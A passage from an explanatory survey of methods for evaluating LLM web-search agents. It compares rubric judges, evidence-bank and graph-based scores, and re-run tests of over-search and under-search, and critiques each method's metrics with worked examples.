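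The benefit also depended on the model and the subject. When Weir and colleagues used Qwen3-235B both to write the rubrics and to judge, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on wrong and correct traces) fell from 0.634 to 0.536 on coding but rose in the other two fields. With Claude, it hardly changed on philosophy and psychology questions. The Claude judge caught only 44% of the wrong traces in coding and 43% in maths, even among the traces used to build the rubrics, which suggests that a rubric can describe an error accurately without enabling a judge to recognise it.

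A more basic limitation for search agents is that Weir and colleagues collected errors only from traces with wrong answers. A rubric built this way would miss repeated searches and unsupported claims in runs that reached the right answer, which final-answer accuracy already misses. Developers would need to collect faults from successful runs as well.

### Human preference as a standard

Rubric scores also need to be checked, and many researchers compare them with people's overall preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that require long, cited reports. The benchmark's score is the average of four measures: coverage of the necessary points, the share of paragraphs that are relevant, and two measures of how well citations support claims.

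Five experts read reports in sets of three and ranked them by their own preference, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. They agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time, which is a low standard for the benchmark to match. It agreed with them 51.6% of the time, almost as often as another expert did.

Preferences were more useful for ranking whole systems, because disagreements over single reports partly average out. For systems, the correlation between the benchmark and the experts was moderate to strong. For individual reports it was only 0.25, or 0.36 when they counted only the cases where the experts agreed. (They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.)

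An overall preference also doesn't show why a reader chose a report. An expert might prefer a report for its coverage even though its citations are worse, and a citation score that correctly ranked it lower would then look wrong. Hwang and colleagues conclude that checking a measure requires labels for that measure, preferably from subject experts. Their annotators marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage and checked whether sources supported five to eight central claims in each report.

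These experts judged reports, which don't show how often the agent repeated a search. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) comes closer by collecting votes on individual steps as well as final reports, but a vote against a step doesn't show whether the voter thought it was redundant, unsupported or just badly written. Labelling each quality separately avoids this problem if people can agree on the labels. SeekBench dropped or merged several fields because its annotators couldn't agree on how to label them.

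### Combining scores into one number

A single number makes agents easy to rank, but the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose two agents have these scores, where 1 is best:

| Quality or total | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Information density | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Non-redundancy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Total with 70% on groundedness, 15% on each of the others | 0.77 | 0.66 |

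Agent B scores higher when the three qualities have equal weight, and agent A scores higher when groundedness counts for 70%. If the other two qualities share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when groundedness counts for about 54%. Most people would probably want A for medical questions, but B might be better for a quick first look at a topic.

Even with equal weights, some behaviors and qualities affect the results more than others. A repeated search lowers both density and non-redundancy, which together make up two-thirds of the total. Qualities on which agents differ more also affect the ranking more. In *Reading Is Not Reasoning*, each of the five qualities makes up a fifth of the maximum score, but evidence uptake and entity tracking together account for 56% of the gap between the text agent and AgentOCR, while stopping accounts for 8%.

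Very different runs can also receive the same total. Lee and colleagues award 5 points for the correct final order, 2 for raising the right issues and 3 for settling them correctly. An answer that gets the order right without discussing any issues scores 5, as does one that raises and settles every issue correctly but gets the order wrong. When they trained a small model on this score, its conclusions became more accurate but it covered fewer issues, a loss that would be easy to overlook in the total.

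### Writing a rubric

The evidence favours small questions about things a judge can point to in the run. For search agents, these could be counts, and each count should appear in the judge's prompt with its full definition:

| Quality | What to count | Orrin Library run |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Factual claims that the retrieved text supports, out of all factual claims | 2 of 3 |
| Information density | Searches that returned a required fact for the first time, out of all searches | 2 of 4 |
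| Repetition | Searches that repeated an earlier query or result, out of all searches | 1 of 4 |
| Early stopping | Required facts that still lacked support when the agent answered | 1, the river |

Counts like these avoid some of the problems with vague scales. A plan contains no factual claim, so it doesn't lower groundedness. An invented statistic doesn't raise density, because no search returned it. Searching too little and searching too much have separate rows. The judge still has to decide what counts as a claim and which facts the question requires, so people should label a sample of runs for each row.

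If a quality needs a scale instead of a count, the rubric should describe poor work as well as good work. *ARBOR* (2026), which generates rubrics during training, requires this of every rubric. It also requires each rubric to give different scores to the runs under comparison. The second requirement makes sense for training but is a bad rule for evaluation, because a developer would need to know if every agent made unsupported claims, even though a groundedness score wouldn't separate them.

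## Computing scores from a record of the evidence

A judge that fills in a rubric of counts still has to read the whole run and keep track of it. Another approach is to store what each search returned and calculate scores from that record with a formula. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents, with one formula for wasted searching and another for support. Both formulas rely on other models, and the one for wasted searching also needs the gold answer.

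### Information gain and repeated exploration

TRACE measures whether each search brought the agent closer to the gold answer. An encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, processes each result and the gold answer. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. If r(t) is the similarity between result t and the gold answer, the marginal information gain of search t is

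g(t) = max(0, r(t) − highest earlier r).

So a search has a gain only if its result is closer to the gold answer than every earlier result. When two searches in a row have no gain, the second costs extra:

p(t) = 1 + α × s(t) if g(t) = g(t − 1) = 0, and p(t) = 1 otherwise,

where s(t) is the similarity between result t and the result before it. Efficiency sets a small bonus for long runs against the total cost:

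E = (1 + γ ln T) / (1 + ln Σ c(t)p(t)),

where T is the number of actions and c(t) is the basic cost of each. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.05.

Here is the Orrin Library run with invented similarities, including 0.4 between the results of searches 2 and 3.

| Search | Result | Similarity to gold answer | Gain | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page naming the architect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
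| 2 | The same page | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Page on architecture awards | 0.20 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Page giving the birthplace | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1 |

If each search counts as 1 before the penalty, the penalty raises the total from 4 to 4.2 and lowers efficiency from 0.448 to 0.439. Doubling γ to 0.1 would raise the two efficiency scores to 0.477 and 0.468 and leave the gap between them about the same.

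The penalty falls on the wrong search. Search 2 repeats search 1 exactly but isn't penalized, because search 1 had a gain. Search 3 is penalized only because it came after the repeat, even though it returned a new page. An agent that repeated each of its productive searches once would never be penalized. The repeats would still lengthen the run, which affects efficiency much more than the penalty does. With only searches 1 and 4, efficiency would be 0.611.

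The rule also requires a gain of exactly zero. If search 2 had returned the same page with a slightly different excerpt and a similarity of 0.301, it would have counted as progress, and search 3 would not have been penalized either.

A more basic difficulty is that the gold answer is the name of a river, and there is no reason to expect a page about an architect to resemble it. The architect's page has a similarity of 0.30 in the table, but a real encoder might rate the useless awards page higher. When a question needs several facts, the page an agent needs first may have little in common with the final answer, so information gain probably works best for the last step.

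Chen and colleagues don't publish the costs of the actions, which makes their efficiency scores hard to interpret. If every action cost 1, no run of two or more actions could score above about 0.61, yet every agent in their main results averages at least 0.68. A ten-action run without penalties would need an average cost of about 0.13 per action to score 0.88, the figure for one of their agents. Efficiency scores can therefore be compared only between agents scored with the same costs.

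### Grounding as a geometric mean

For groundedness, TRACE splits the final answer into claims. An entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that one text implies another, then compares each claim with the evidence the agent cited for it. The score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

G = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose the Orrin Library agent included all three of its claims in its final answer, and the model gave 0.02 to the claim about the river and 0.95 to each of the others. The geometric mean is 0.26, while the ordinary average is 0.64, close to the 2 out of 3 from a simple count. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that one invented claim would pull the whole score down.

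That works well for short answers, but a longer answer with nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.02 would still score 0.65, so an agent can offset an invented claim by adding well-supported ones. The formula is also very sensitive to differences that mean little. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.002 both mean that the evidence doesn't support the claim, but changing one to the other would cut the Orrin Library score from 0.26 to 0.12. Setting a minimum probability, such as 0.05, would limit this effect.

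This score covers only the final answer, so an unsupported assumption that misled the agent affects the score only if it also appears in that answer. That may be one reason grounding averages between 0.80 and 0.97 in Chen and colleagues' results, while no agent's reasoning quality index in SeekBench exceeded 0.27.

### How the combined score re-ranks agents

Chen and colleagues define cognitive quality, C, as the average of grounding and a robustness score, which falls the longer an agent takes to find useful evidence after meeting a misleading page. A run's overall utility is √(E × C) if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

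These are the results for seven agents on the main set of 500 tasks. The last column, calculated separately, is accuracy multiplied by reported utility.

| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Grounding | Utility | Accuracy × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
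| WebSailor-V2 | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AgentFounder | 60.1% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Among the five open agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 comes first on accuracy but fourth on utility, mostly because of its low efficiency. AgentFounder moves from third to first. Gemini also overtakes OpenAI.

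But the utilities don't fit the formula. AgentFounder answered 60.1% of questions correctly and should have scored 0 on the rest. Even if every correct run had scored a perfect 1, its average utility would be 0.601, but Chen and colleagues report 0.81. Every other agent in the table except DeepSeek-V3.1 also has a utility above its accuracy. The paper's pseudocode includes the zeros in the scores it aggregates, and the appendix doesn't explain the averaging.

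The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues averaged over correct runs only. Utility would then measure how well an agent works when it succeeds, regardless of how often it succeeds. Multiplying by accuracy accounts for the failures. After this adjustment, AgentFounder and WebSailor-V2 are level, as are the two commercial agents, while DeepSeek-V3.1 is still fourth of the five open agents. DeepSeek-V3.1's fall in the ranking therefore seems justified, but AgentFounder's lead may come from leaving out the failures.

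Chen and colleagues argue for a combined score partly because its components rank the agents differently. Random scores would also rank them differently, so the disagreement doesn't show that the combined ranking is right. Another of their results raises doubts about information gain, which they use in the robustness score to determine when an agent has recovered. On tasks that all contained a misleading page, an agent with a robustness score of 0.81 lost 21.2 percentage points of accuracy compared with the main set, while an agent with a score of 0.65 lost 20.7. If the score measured robustness well, the first agent should have lost less than the second, though two agents are too few for a firm conclusion.

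### A bank of earlier evidence

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a framework also called TRACE, which has little in common with the other TRACE. A program stores every tool call, with its input and result, in an "evidence bank", and a language model answers narrow questions about the contents.

The first question comes after the run: what is the smallest set of entries from which someone could deduce the final answer? Then

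efficiency = entries in the smallest set / all entries.

To measure hallucination, the model checks whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the entries collected before it. The hallucination score is the share of steps that fail this check. A third measure, adaptivity, covers how the agent responds when a tool is unavailable.

In the Orrin Library run, the smallest set would contain searches 1 and 4 (or 2 and 4), so efficiency is 2 out of 4, the same as information density counted by searches. The repeated search counts as waste wherever it falls in the run. Kim and colleagues tested whether order affects the score by rearranging the steps of efficient runs in ways that still worked. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, efficiency stayed high, at 98.7 out of 100.

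Only the agent's last thought, about the Tarrow, contains information that isn't in the bank, so one of the five steps is a hallucination and the other four pass. SeekBench's index gave the same steps a groundedness of 0.2 because it counts plans as ungrounded. Kim and colleagues' definition doesn't penalize plans, but it counts a true statement from parametric knowledge as a hallucination.

The efficiency measure discourages checking. In one example, GPT-4.1 had already found the name "Regency Cafe" but made another tool call to check it. It scored lower than Qwen-72B, which answered without checking. Across all tasks, however, GPT-4.1 hallucinated less than Qwen-72B.

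### Testing the bank on labelled runs

To test the method, Kim and colleagues started with correct runs and had GPT-4o add wasteful steps to some copies and hallucinations to others. Three language models checked the edits, and a person reviewed a sample. The resulting 761 runs include 171 with wasteful steps and 251 with hallucinations. The table shows the percentage of steps each evaluator labelled correctly, first as a plain judge reading the full run and then using the bank.

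| Evaluator | Efficiency, plain | Efficiency, bank | Hallucination, plain | Hallucination, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

The bank clearly helped evaluators find wasted steps in these runs. In a second set of 735 runs, it changed the accuracy of the four larger models by less than two points, but the smallest model's accuracy rose by 19 points.

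The hallucination figures are less impressive than they look, because most steps were sound. Suppose the averages cover all 761 runs and one step in five was faulty in each of the 251 runs with hallucinations. An evaluator that never flagged a hallucination would then be right on 93% of steps. We would need separate rates for misses and false alarms to know how many hallucinations the evaluators caught. The tasks also involved images and calculators as well as searching, so the results may not carry over to a bank of long web pages.

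With real agents, the choice of evaluator can change a score greatly. On average, 82% of Llama 3.1 8B's steps were free of hallucination, but the figure was 68% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator and 95% with Llama 3.3 70B. The order of the stronger agents was more consistent, and all four evaluators ranked o3-mini ahead of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 ahead of Qwen-72B. Mistral-7B scored 99.9% while getting almost nothing right, because it usually gave up without making any claims that could be unsupported.

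Kim and colleagues measured efficiency mainly on runs with correct answers. They found that almost every agent was less efficient on failed runs. To compare agents overall, they suggest a weighted product of accuracy and efficiency, which is close to the measure in the last column of the table of re-ranked agents.

*InfoDeepSeek* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the live web, separately measures answer accuracy, the accuracy of the retrieved information, how effectively the agent used its evidence, and how compact that evidence was.

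### Tracing evidence from query to answer

A bank of evidence shows what the agent had found at each point, but not which later searches relied on it. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds this information by turning each run into a graph. The graph has a node for the question, one for each query with its results, one for the final answer and one for the model's prior knowledge. Four types of edge connect them. The last column shows how well the program's edges matched those in graphs made by people.

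| Edge | Connects | Meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-use | Question to query | The query targets a requirement in the question | 0.957 |
| Evidence-use | Query to later query or answer | The later item uses a fact that the query retrieved | 0.769 |
| Failure-response | Query to later query | The later query responds to an explicit failure | 0.759 |
| Prior-knowledge | Prior knowledge to query or answer | Neither the question nor earlier results supplied the content | 0.758 |

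Suppose the Orrin Library agent's full answer was "the Tarrow, which flows through Halmouth". Search 4 supplied Halmouth, so it gets an edge to the answer. No search supplied the Tarrow, so prior knowledge also gets an edge to the answer. Search 4 needed the architect's name, which searches 1 and 2 had both returned. When two queries supply the same fact, the program keeps only the more recent query, on the grounds that language models rely most on the latest copy of repeated information. The evidence therefore runs from search 2 to search 4 to the answer, and searches 1 and 3 have no path to the answer.

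Two of the four queries lie on a path to the answer, a ratio that Sang and colleagues call query efficiency. Crediting the duplicate instead of the original doesn't change the total, but it seems odd, and it would mislead a reader who wanted to know which search was unnecessary.

### Building and checking the graphs

An ordinary program extracts the queries, results and obvious failures, and adds constraint-use edges where a query explicitly mentions a requirement. GPT-5.2 then takes one query at a time and decides which earlier results contributed to it. This costs about $1.88 per run.

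Sang and colleagues compared the graphs with 100 made by people, which contained 7,432 edges in total. Two annotators labelled each run independently, and five of the paper's authors settled the disputed edges. The mean F1 was 0.860. With three other models in place of GPT-5.2, the mean F1 was between 0.814 and 0.846.

About one in five of the evidence-use edges the program drew was wrong, and these edges matter most for groundedness. The human graphs may also be biased towards the program's, because the labelling tool showed annotators the program's constraint-use edges and a list of candidate sources for each query. Sang and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed on edges before the authors intervened.

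Breaking the work into small decisions greatly improved the results. When GPT-5.2 drew a whole graph in one step, about half of its edges were right, but it found only 4% of the edges in the human graphs, for an F1 of 0.072.

### From graphs to diagnostics

Sang and colleagues calculate three diagnostics from each graph, with different versions for sequential and parallel questions. A sequential question has requirements that depend on each other. In the Orrin Library question, for example, the agent can't look up a birthplace until it knows who the architect is. In a parallel question, the agent can check each requirement separately.

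| Diagnostic | Sequential questions | Parallel questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the support | Share of the evidence-use edges leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | Share of those edges that go directly to the answer |
| Requirements covered | Share addressed along the longest path | Share addressed by queries that directly support the answer |
| Reliance on prior knowledge | Whether the answer draws on it directly | How much unsupported content went into the queries that directly support the answer |

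The Orrin Library run scores well on shape because all the evidence that reached the answer lies on one path. But that path covers only two of the three requirements, and the answer draws on prior knowledge. A fifth search for the river would have fixed both faults.

Coverage measures what the agent asked about, regardless of what it found, because the program counts a requirement as covered if the words of a query overlap with it. An agent could search for the river, get an irrelevant page and still receive credit. The ledger in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* is stricter because it records whether the results support each requirement.

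### Do the diagnostics predict correct answers?

Sang and colleagues applied the diagnostics to 1,350 runs by five agents on 270 questions. Three of the agents shared the same search program but used different models. The questions came from BrowseComp (150, all sequential), WebWalker-Hard (70, all parallel) and DeepSearchQA (25 sequential and 25 parallel). The runs varied widely in size, and on BrowseComp the median graph had 103 nodes for the agent MiroThinker and six for the Tongyi search program with Qwen3-32B.

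The researchers put the three diagnostics on a common scale, added them up and tested how well the total separated an agent's correct runs from its incorrect ones. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages for the four groups of questions ranged from 0.840 to 0.856.

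These results are good, but question difficulty could explain part of them. A hard question may lead to both a tangled search and a wrong answer, even if the tangle didn't cause the error. As a check, Sang and colleagues built a predictor from simple counts, such as the number of searches and the share of repeated queries. Its AUC was 0.775 on BrowseComp and 0.737 on WebWalker-Hard, compared with 0.855 and 0.840 for the graph score. On DeepSearchQA, it was barely better than chance. The graphs add information, but simple counts provide most of the benefit on the two larger benchmarks.

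A query's position in the graph mattered. On BrowseComp, the share of requirements covered along the path to the answer had an AUC of 0.764, while the share covered anywhere in the run had an AUC of 0.459, slightly worse than guessing. An agent may mention every requirement at some point and then answer without using what it found.

Use of prior knowledge was a less reliable warning sign. By itself, low reliance on prior knowledge had an AUC of 0.707 on BrowseComp but 0.305 on the parallel DeepSearchQA questions, where correct runs usually relied on it more. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 25 of those questions and one agent answered just three correctly. Still, unsupported content can be right, and a groundedness measure shouldn't have to predict accuracy to be useful.

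### Comparison with LLM judges

GPT-5.2 also judged the same runs without the graphs. It had to predict whether each final answer was correct without seeing the gold answer or using its own knowledge.

| Method | Right verdicts | Correct runs accepted | Accepted runs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the list of queries | 67.7% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Judge with the full run | 73.8% | 47.5% | 83.7% |
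| Graph score | 77.6% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The full-run judge was too strict, rejecting more than half of the correct runs, but the runs it accepted were correct more often than those the graph score accepted. The comparison also favored the graph score, because Sang and colleagues set its pass mark for each agent and group of questions using other questions whose outcomes they knew, but did not calibrate the judge's strictness.

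Ranking runs by the judge's confidence would have been fairer, because it needs no pass mark. The researchers report this only for the judge that saw the list of queries, whose average AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.77, well below the graph score's. The judge that saw the full run might have done better, and its comparison with the graph score matters most for anyone choosing between the two methods.

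### When the score and the answer disagree

Sang and colleagues then examined 100 runs where the graph score did not match the outcome. In 68 of them, the score was high but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32, the score was low but the answer was right.

One of the high-scoring errors came from the Tongyi program with Qwen3-32B. The agent decided without evidence that the clues in a question pointed to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting material about them and retrieved facts that contradicted the question. It still scored high because its queries used the question's requirements in an orderly chain. Among the low-scoring successes, one agent reached the right answer through near-duplicate queries, and a few others relied on prior knowledge that happened to be correct.

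The low-scoring successes support the researchers' claim that the graphs contain information that accuracy leaves out, since those runs had faults. The high-scoring errors are more of a problem, because an agent that fixes on the wrong person early and then searches methodically can look well grounded. The graph shows that evidence reached the answer, but not whether it satisfied the question. A language model also helped to classify the disagreements, so this check isn't independent of LLM judging.

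### Tracing wrong answers back through a run

In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a wrong answer and looking for related steps. They ran 16 models on 100 web search tasks. A judge split each response into answer groups, each with one proposed answer and the pages cited for it, and then opened only those pages. A group was correct if the pages supported every requirement that applied to it, and unverifiable if none of the pages would load.

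This stage checks groundedness without a gold answer. The judge agreed with a human reviewer on 94.5% of 946 groups (kappa = 0.90). A second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.0% of a smaller sample, so the judge did about as well as another person. The reviewers didn't check how the judge had divided the responses into groups.

In the next stage, two judges examined each round of the run together with the final response and the verdicts on it. They flagged 6,545 rounds as "failure nodes", of which 3,664 were linked to a wrong answer. The name is misleading because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the judges may flag a round that contains a correct page contradicting the final answer. In that case, the agent's search was fine and the mistake came later.

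A separate audit looked for rounds in which the agent had committed to an error. It found none among the rounds it reviewed, although the automatic procedure had raised 349 flags in them. In another check, a reviewer confirmed 311 of 317 links, but the round and the answer only had to share something specific, such as a name, a web address or a price. The flags could save time for someone investigating a wrong answer, but they don't locate the step that caused it. The expert labels in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* are much better suited to testing whether a method can locate that step.

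### What the formulas still depend on

All of these scores depend on a model's judgement somewhere, and some also need a gold answer.

| Score | Use of a gold answer | Use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, Chen and colleagues | Every result is compared with it | An encoder measures similarity |
| Grounding, Chen and colleagues | None | An entailment model checks each claim |
| Utility, Chen and colleagues | Wrong answers score 0 | GPT-4 Turbo decides whether the answer is correct |
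| Efficiency, Kim and colleagues | Selects the correct runs | A language model picks the smallest set of evidence |
| Hallucination, Kim and colleagues | None | A language model checks each thought |
| Graph score, Sang and colleagues | Sets the pass mark, but isn't needed for the graph | A language model draws many of the edges and helps to list the requirements |
| Answer groups, Liu and colleagues | None | A language model writes the requirements and checks the cited pages |

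Questions from real users don't come with gold answers, so a developer can't use Chen and colleagues' efficiency measure on them, because it needs one. Their grounding measure and the graphs would still work.

Encoders and entailment models need less compute than an LLM judge, but they can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report comparing either with human labels. Having people label a few hundred search results as useful or useless would be enough to show whether information gain identifies the useful ones.

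## Re-running agents without a search or its results

A record of a run shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done without a search. To find out, researchers can re-run the agent from the same point without the search, or with different results, and compare the answers. Re-runs can test both whether the agent needed the search and whether it used what it found.

### Cutting the run before a search

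Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, used re-runs to measure over-search. They tested Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The test works like this:

1. A language model, QwQ-32B, splits the run into steps. A search step contains reasoning, a query and results, while a non-search step usually contains only reasoning.
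2. For each search step, the researchers keep everything up to the end of the reasoning before the query and cut the rest.
3. They add a sentence committing the agent to answer the query from its own knowledge, and the same model continues from there without searching.
4. QwQ-32B compares the new answer with the one the agent reached after searching. If they are equivalent, the search counts as over-search.

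By this test, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's counted as over-search. The cut run still contains the results of earlier searches, so a search can count as over-search either because the model knew the fact from training or because it had already retrieved it. The overall rate doesn't separate the two cases.

Wu and colleagues say the agents could have answered correctly without these searches, but the test compares the two answers with each other, not with a gold answer. If both are wrong in the same way, the search counts as over-search even though the agent needed better information. If the model would have answered correctly without the search but a bad page led it to a wrong answer, the answers differ and the search counts as necessary.

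The test also doesn't account for useful information on a page beyond the answer to the query. If the page naming the Orrin Library's architect had also included the architect's birthplace, search 1 would have been useful even to a model that could already name the architect.

As a second check, Wu and colleagues compared the number of searches with the dataset's count of the reasoning steps each question needs. Search-R1 made more searches than steps on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions, and R1-Searcher did so on 10.6%. Search-R1's accuracy on MuSiQue was 17% when it made extra searches and 31% when the numbers matched, so many of the extra searches may have been attempts to recover on hard questions rather than waste.

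### Failing to search

To measure under-search, Wu and colleagues looked at the steps where the agent didn't search. They gave GPT-4o the question or sub-question the agent was working on and used GPT-4o's reply as the reference answer. They counted a step as under-search if the agent's answer didn't match. This happened in 63% of R1-Searcher's non-search steps and 34% of Search-R1's.

These are really error rates. Wu and colleagues didn't re-run the steps with a search added, so we don't know how many of the errors a search would have fixed. An agent that has the right pages but miscalculates someone's age counts as under-searching. GPT-4o's own mistakes also count against the agent. In the Orrin Library run, the unsupported claim about the Tarrow would pass if GPT-4o also named the Tarrow, and fail if GPT-4o named another river.

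*MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition. GLM-5.1 judges each run from the question, everything the agent retrieved, the agent's reasoning just before answering, its answer and the gold answer. It flags a run only if the agent should have searched again before answering, so faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence doesn't count. It flagged 35.6% of runs by an agent trained with GiGPO, an existing method that gives credit for individual steps, and 30.1% of runs by the MetaRAG agent. These are shares of runs, so they can't be compared with Wu and colleagues' shares of steps.

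One of their examples shows how another search can help. The agents had to find another name for the earl associated with Mold Castle. The GiGPO agent found that he was Hugh d'Avranches, Earl of Chester, and answered with his title. The MetaRAG agent searched again and found "Hugh the Fat".

This judge should flag the Orrin Library run, because no retrieved page mentions the river. But it also sees that "the Tarrow" is correct, which could make it more lenient. Qi and colleagues report no comparison of the judge with human labels. A re-run could check its verdicts more directly by making the agent search once more in the flagged runs and counting how many wrong answers become right.

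### Two rates for over-search

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate rates for searching on questions that needed no search and for redundant searches within a run. All the agents in this table, including the paper's own agent, SAAS, use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were trained by reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over seven question sets.

| Agent | Question-level over-search | Step-level over-search | Searches per question |
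|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 45.9% | 6.3% | 0.97 |
| Search-R1 | 82.8% | 18.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 100.0% | 19.5% | 2.19 |
| StepSearch | 99.9% | 24.3% | 1.69 |

The question-level rate is the share of questions on which the agent searches at least once, counting only questions the model can answer correctly without searching. Suppose a model can correctly answer 30 out of 100 questions from memory. If the agent searches on every question, its rate is 30/30, or 100%. If it answers 12 of the 30 without searching, its rate is 18/30, or 60%.

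The step-level rate is the share of searches, across all runs, for which the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents. Tang and colleagues call these searches redundant, but the agent may not have repeated anything, because the model could have known the answer from training. In a separate analysis, they call a search redundant if the agent had already retrieved enough evidence. The share of such searches approached 50% in an agent they trained only to give correct answers, but this figure isn't comparable with the 6.3% because the definitions differ.

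The over-search rate depends on both the questions and the method. Search-R1's step-level rate was 37.8% on TriviaQA and 4.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 27.7% for Search-R1 on four question sets combined. Tang and colleagues' rates for the same four sets were all lower, ranging from 4.8% to 25.2%. The two teams may have used different versions of the agent, and they compared the answers differently, so over-search rates from different papers shouldn't go in the same ranking.

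### The test on the Orrin Library run

The results for the invented run depend on the model's prior knowledge. The last two columns apply Wu and colleagues' test to two models with no prior knowledge of the birthplace.

| Search | Found a required fact for the first time | Over-search if the model didn't know the architect | Over-search if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who designed the library | Yes | No | Yes |
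| 2. The architect's name again | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. "Ada Venn architect" | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| 4. Venn's place of birth | Yes | No | No |

Search 1 counts as useful when measured by information density, but it is also over-search if the model already knew the architect. So two models could send the same queries and read the same pages, yet have different over-search rates.

Search 3 is hard to classify because its query isn't a definite question, so there is no clear answer to compare. The re-run test is better at finding searches whose answers the agent already had than searches that returned nothing useful.

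### Searches that confirm an answer

An agent that already knew who the architect was may have run search 1 to check its memory. The over-search test counts that search as waste, even though the search raises groundedness. The same conflict arises when an agent looks for a second source for a fact it has already found.

It is reasonable to call such searches wasteful because they take time and money, and the extra results can mislead the agent. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the first search returned enough to identify the actor Toby Kebbell, but the agent kept searching, switched to Tom Hiddleston and got the question wrong.

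An agent has reason to check its memory with a search because it can't know in advance whether the two will agree. If its memory is right nine times in ten, nine checks in ten will look unnecessary afterwards, but the tenth may prevent an error. The over-search rate counts the nine unnecessary checks without measuring the benefit of the tenth. Unlike memory, a search also gives the reader a page to open.

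Which argument is stronger depends on how reliable the model is and how much an error costs. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability p. A search corrects a wrong answer with probability d and spoils a right one with probability h. If an error costs L and a search costs c, checking is worthwhile when

[(1 − p)d − ph] × L > c.

With d = 0.8 and h = 0.01, if answers from memory are right 80% of the time, searching is worthwhile when an error is more than about seven times as bad as an extra search. At 95%, the error has to be about 33 times as bad. At 99%, searching makes the answers slightly less accurate on average, so the only remaining reason to search is to give the reader a source.

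The reliability of an agent's memory varies a lot with the type of fact. Without searching, the Qwen model that Tang and colleagues used answered 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 16.9% of PopQA questions, which ask for facts such as birthplaces and occupations. An agent that can safely rely on its memory for one type of question may need to check nearly every answer for another. Estimates of d and h would be more informative than an over-search rate, and developers could get them by running the same questions with and without the check and counting how many answers improve and how many get worse.

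When an agent acts on its conclusions, an error can do far more harm than an extra search, so a redundancy score would be harmful if it discouraged agents from checking before they act. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence before any action that changes something outside the agent. An agent that refunds a duplicate charge without first confirming that it is a duplicate fails the test, even if the refund was correct. The best of the ten combinations of model and agent software passed 61.1% of the tasks that called for a single action.

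A second source is useful if the first may be wrong and the second is independent of it. A separate record of Venn's birth would guard against a mistake, but a page that copies the first source would not. The re-run test can't distinguish these cases because the model already has the answer in both. Developers could decide which searches to discourage if three types of over-search were reported separately: repeats of earlier results, checks on the model's memory and searches for a second source.

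### How often agents search from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often agents' queries start from their own ideas by tracing where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries relied on something from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved page. In later rounds, the share exceeded 60%. Not all of these queries were confirmation searches, because a model can search for a guess without knowing whether it's right.

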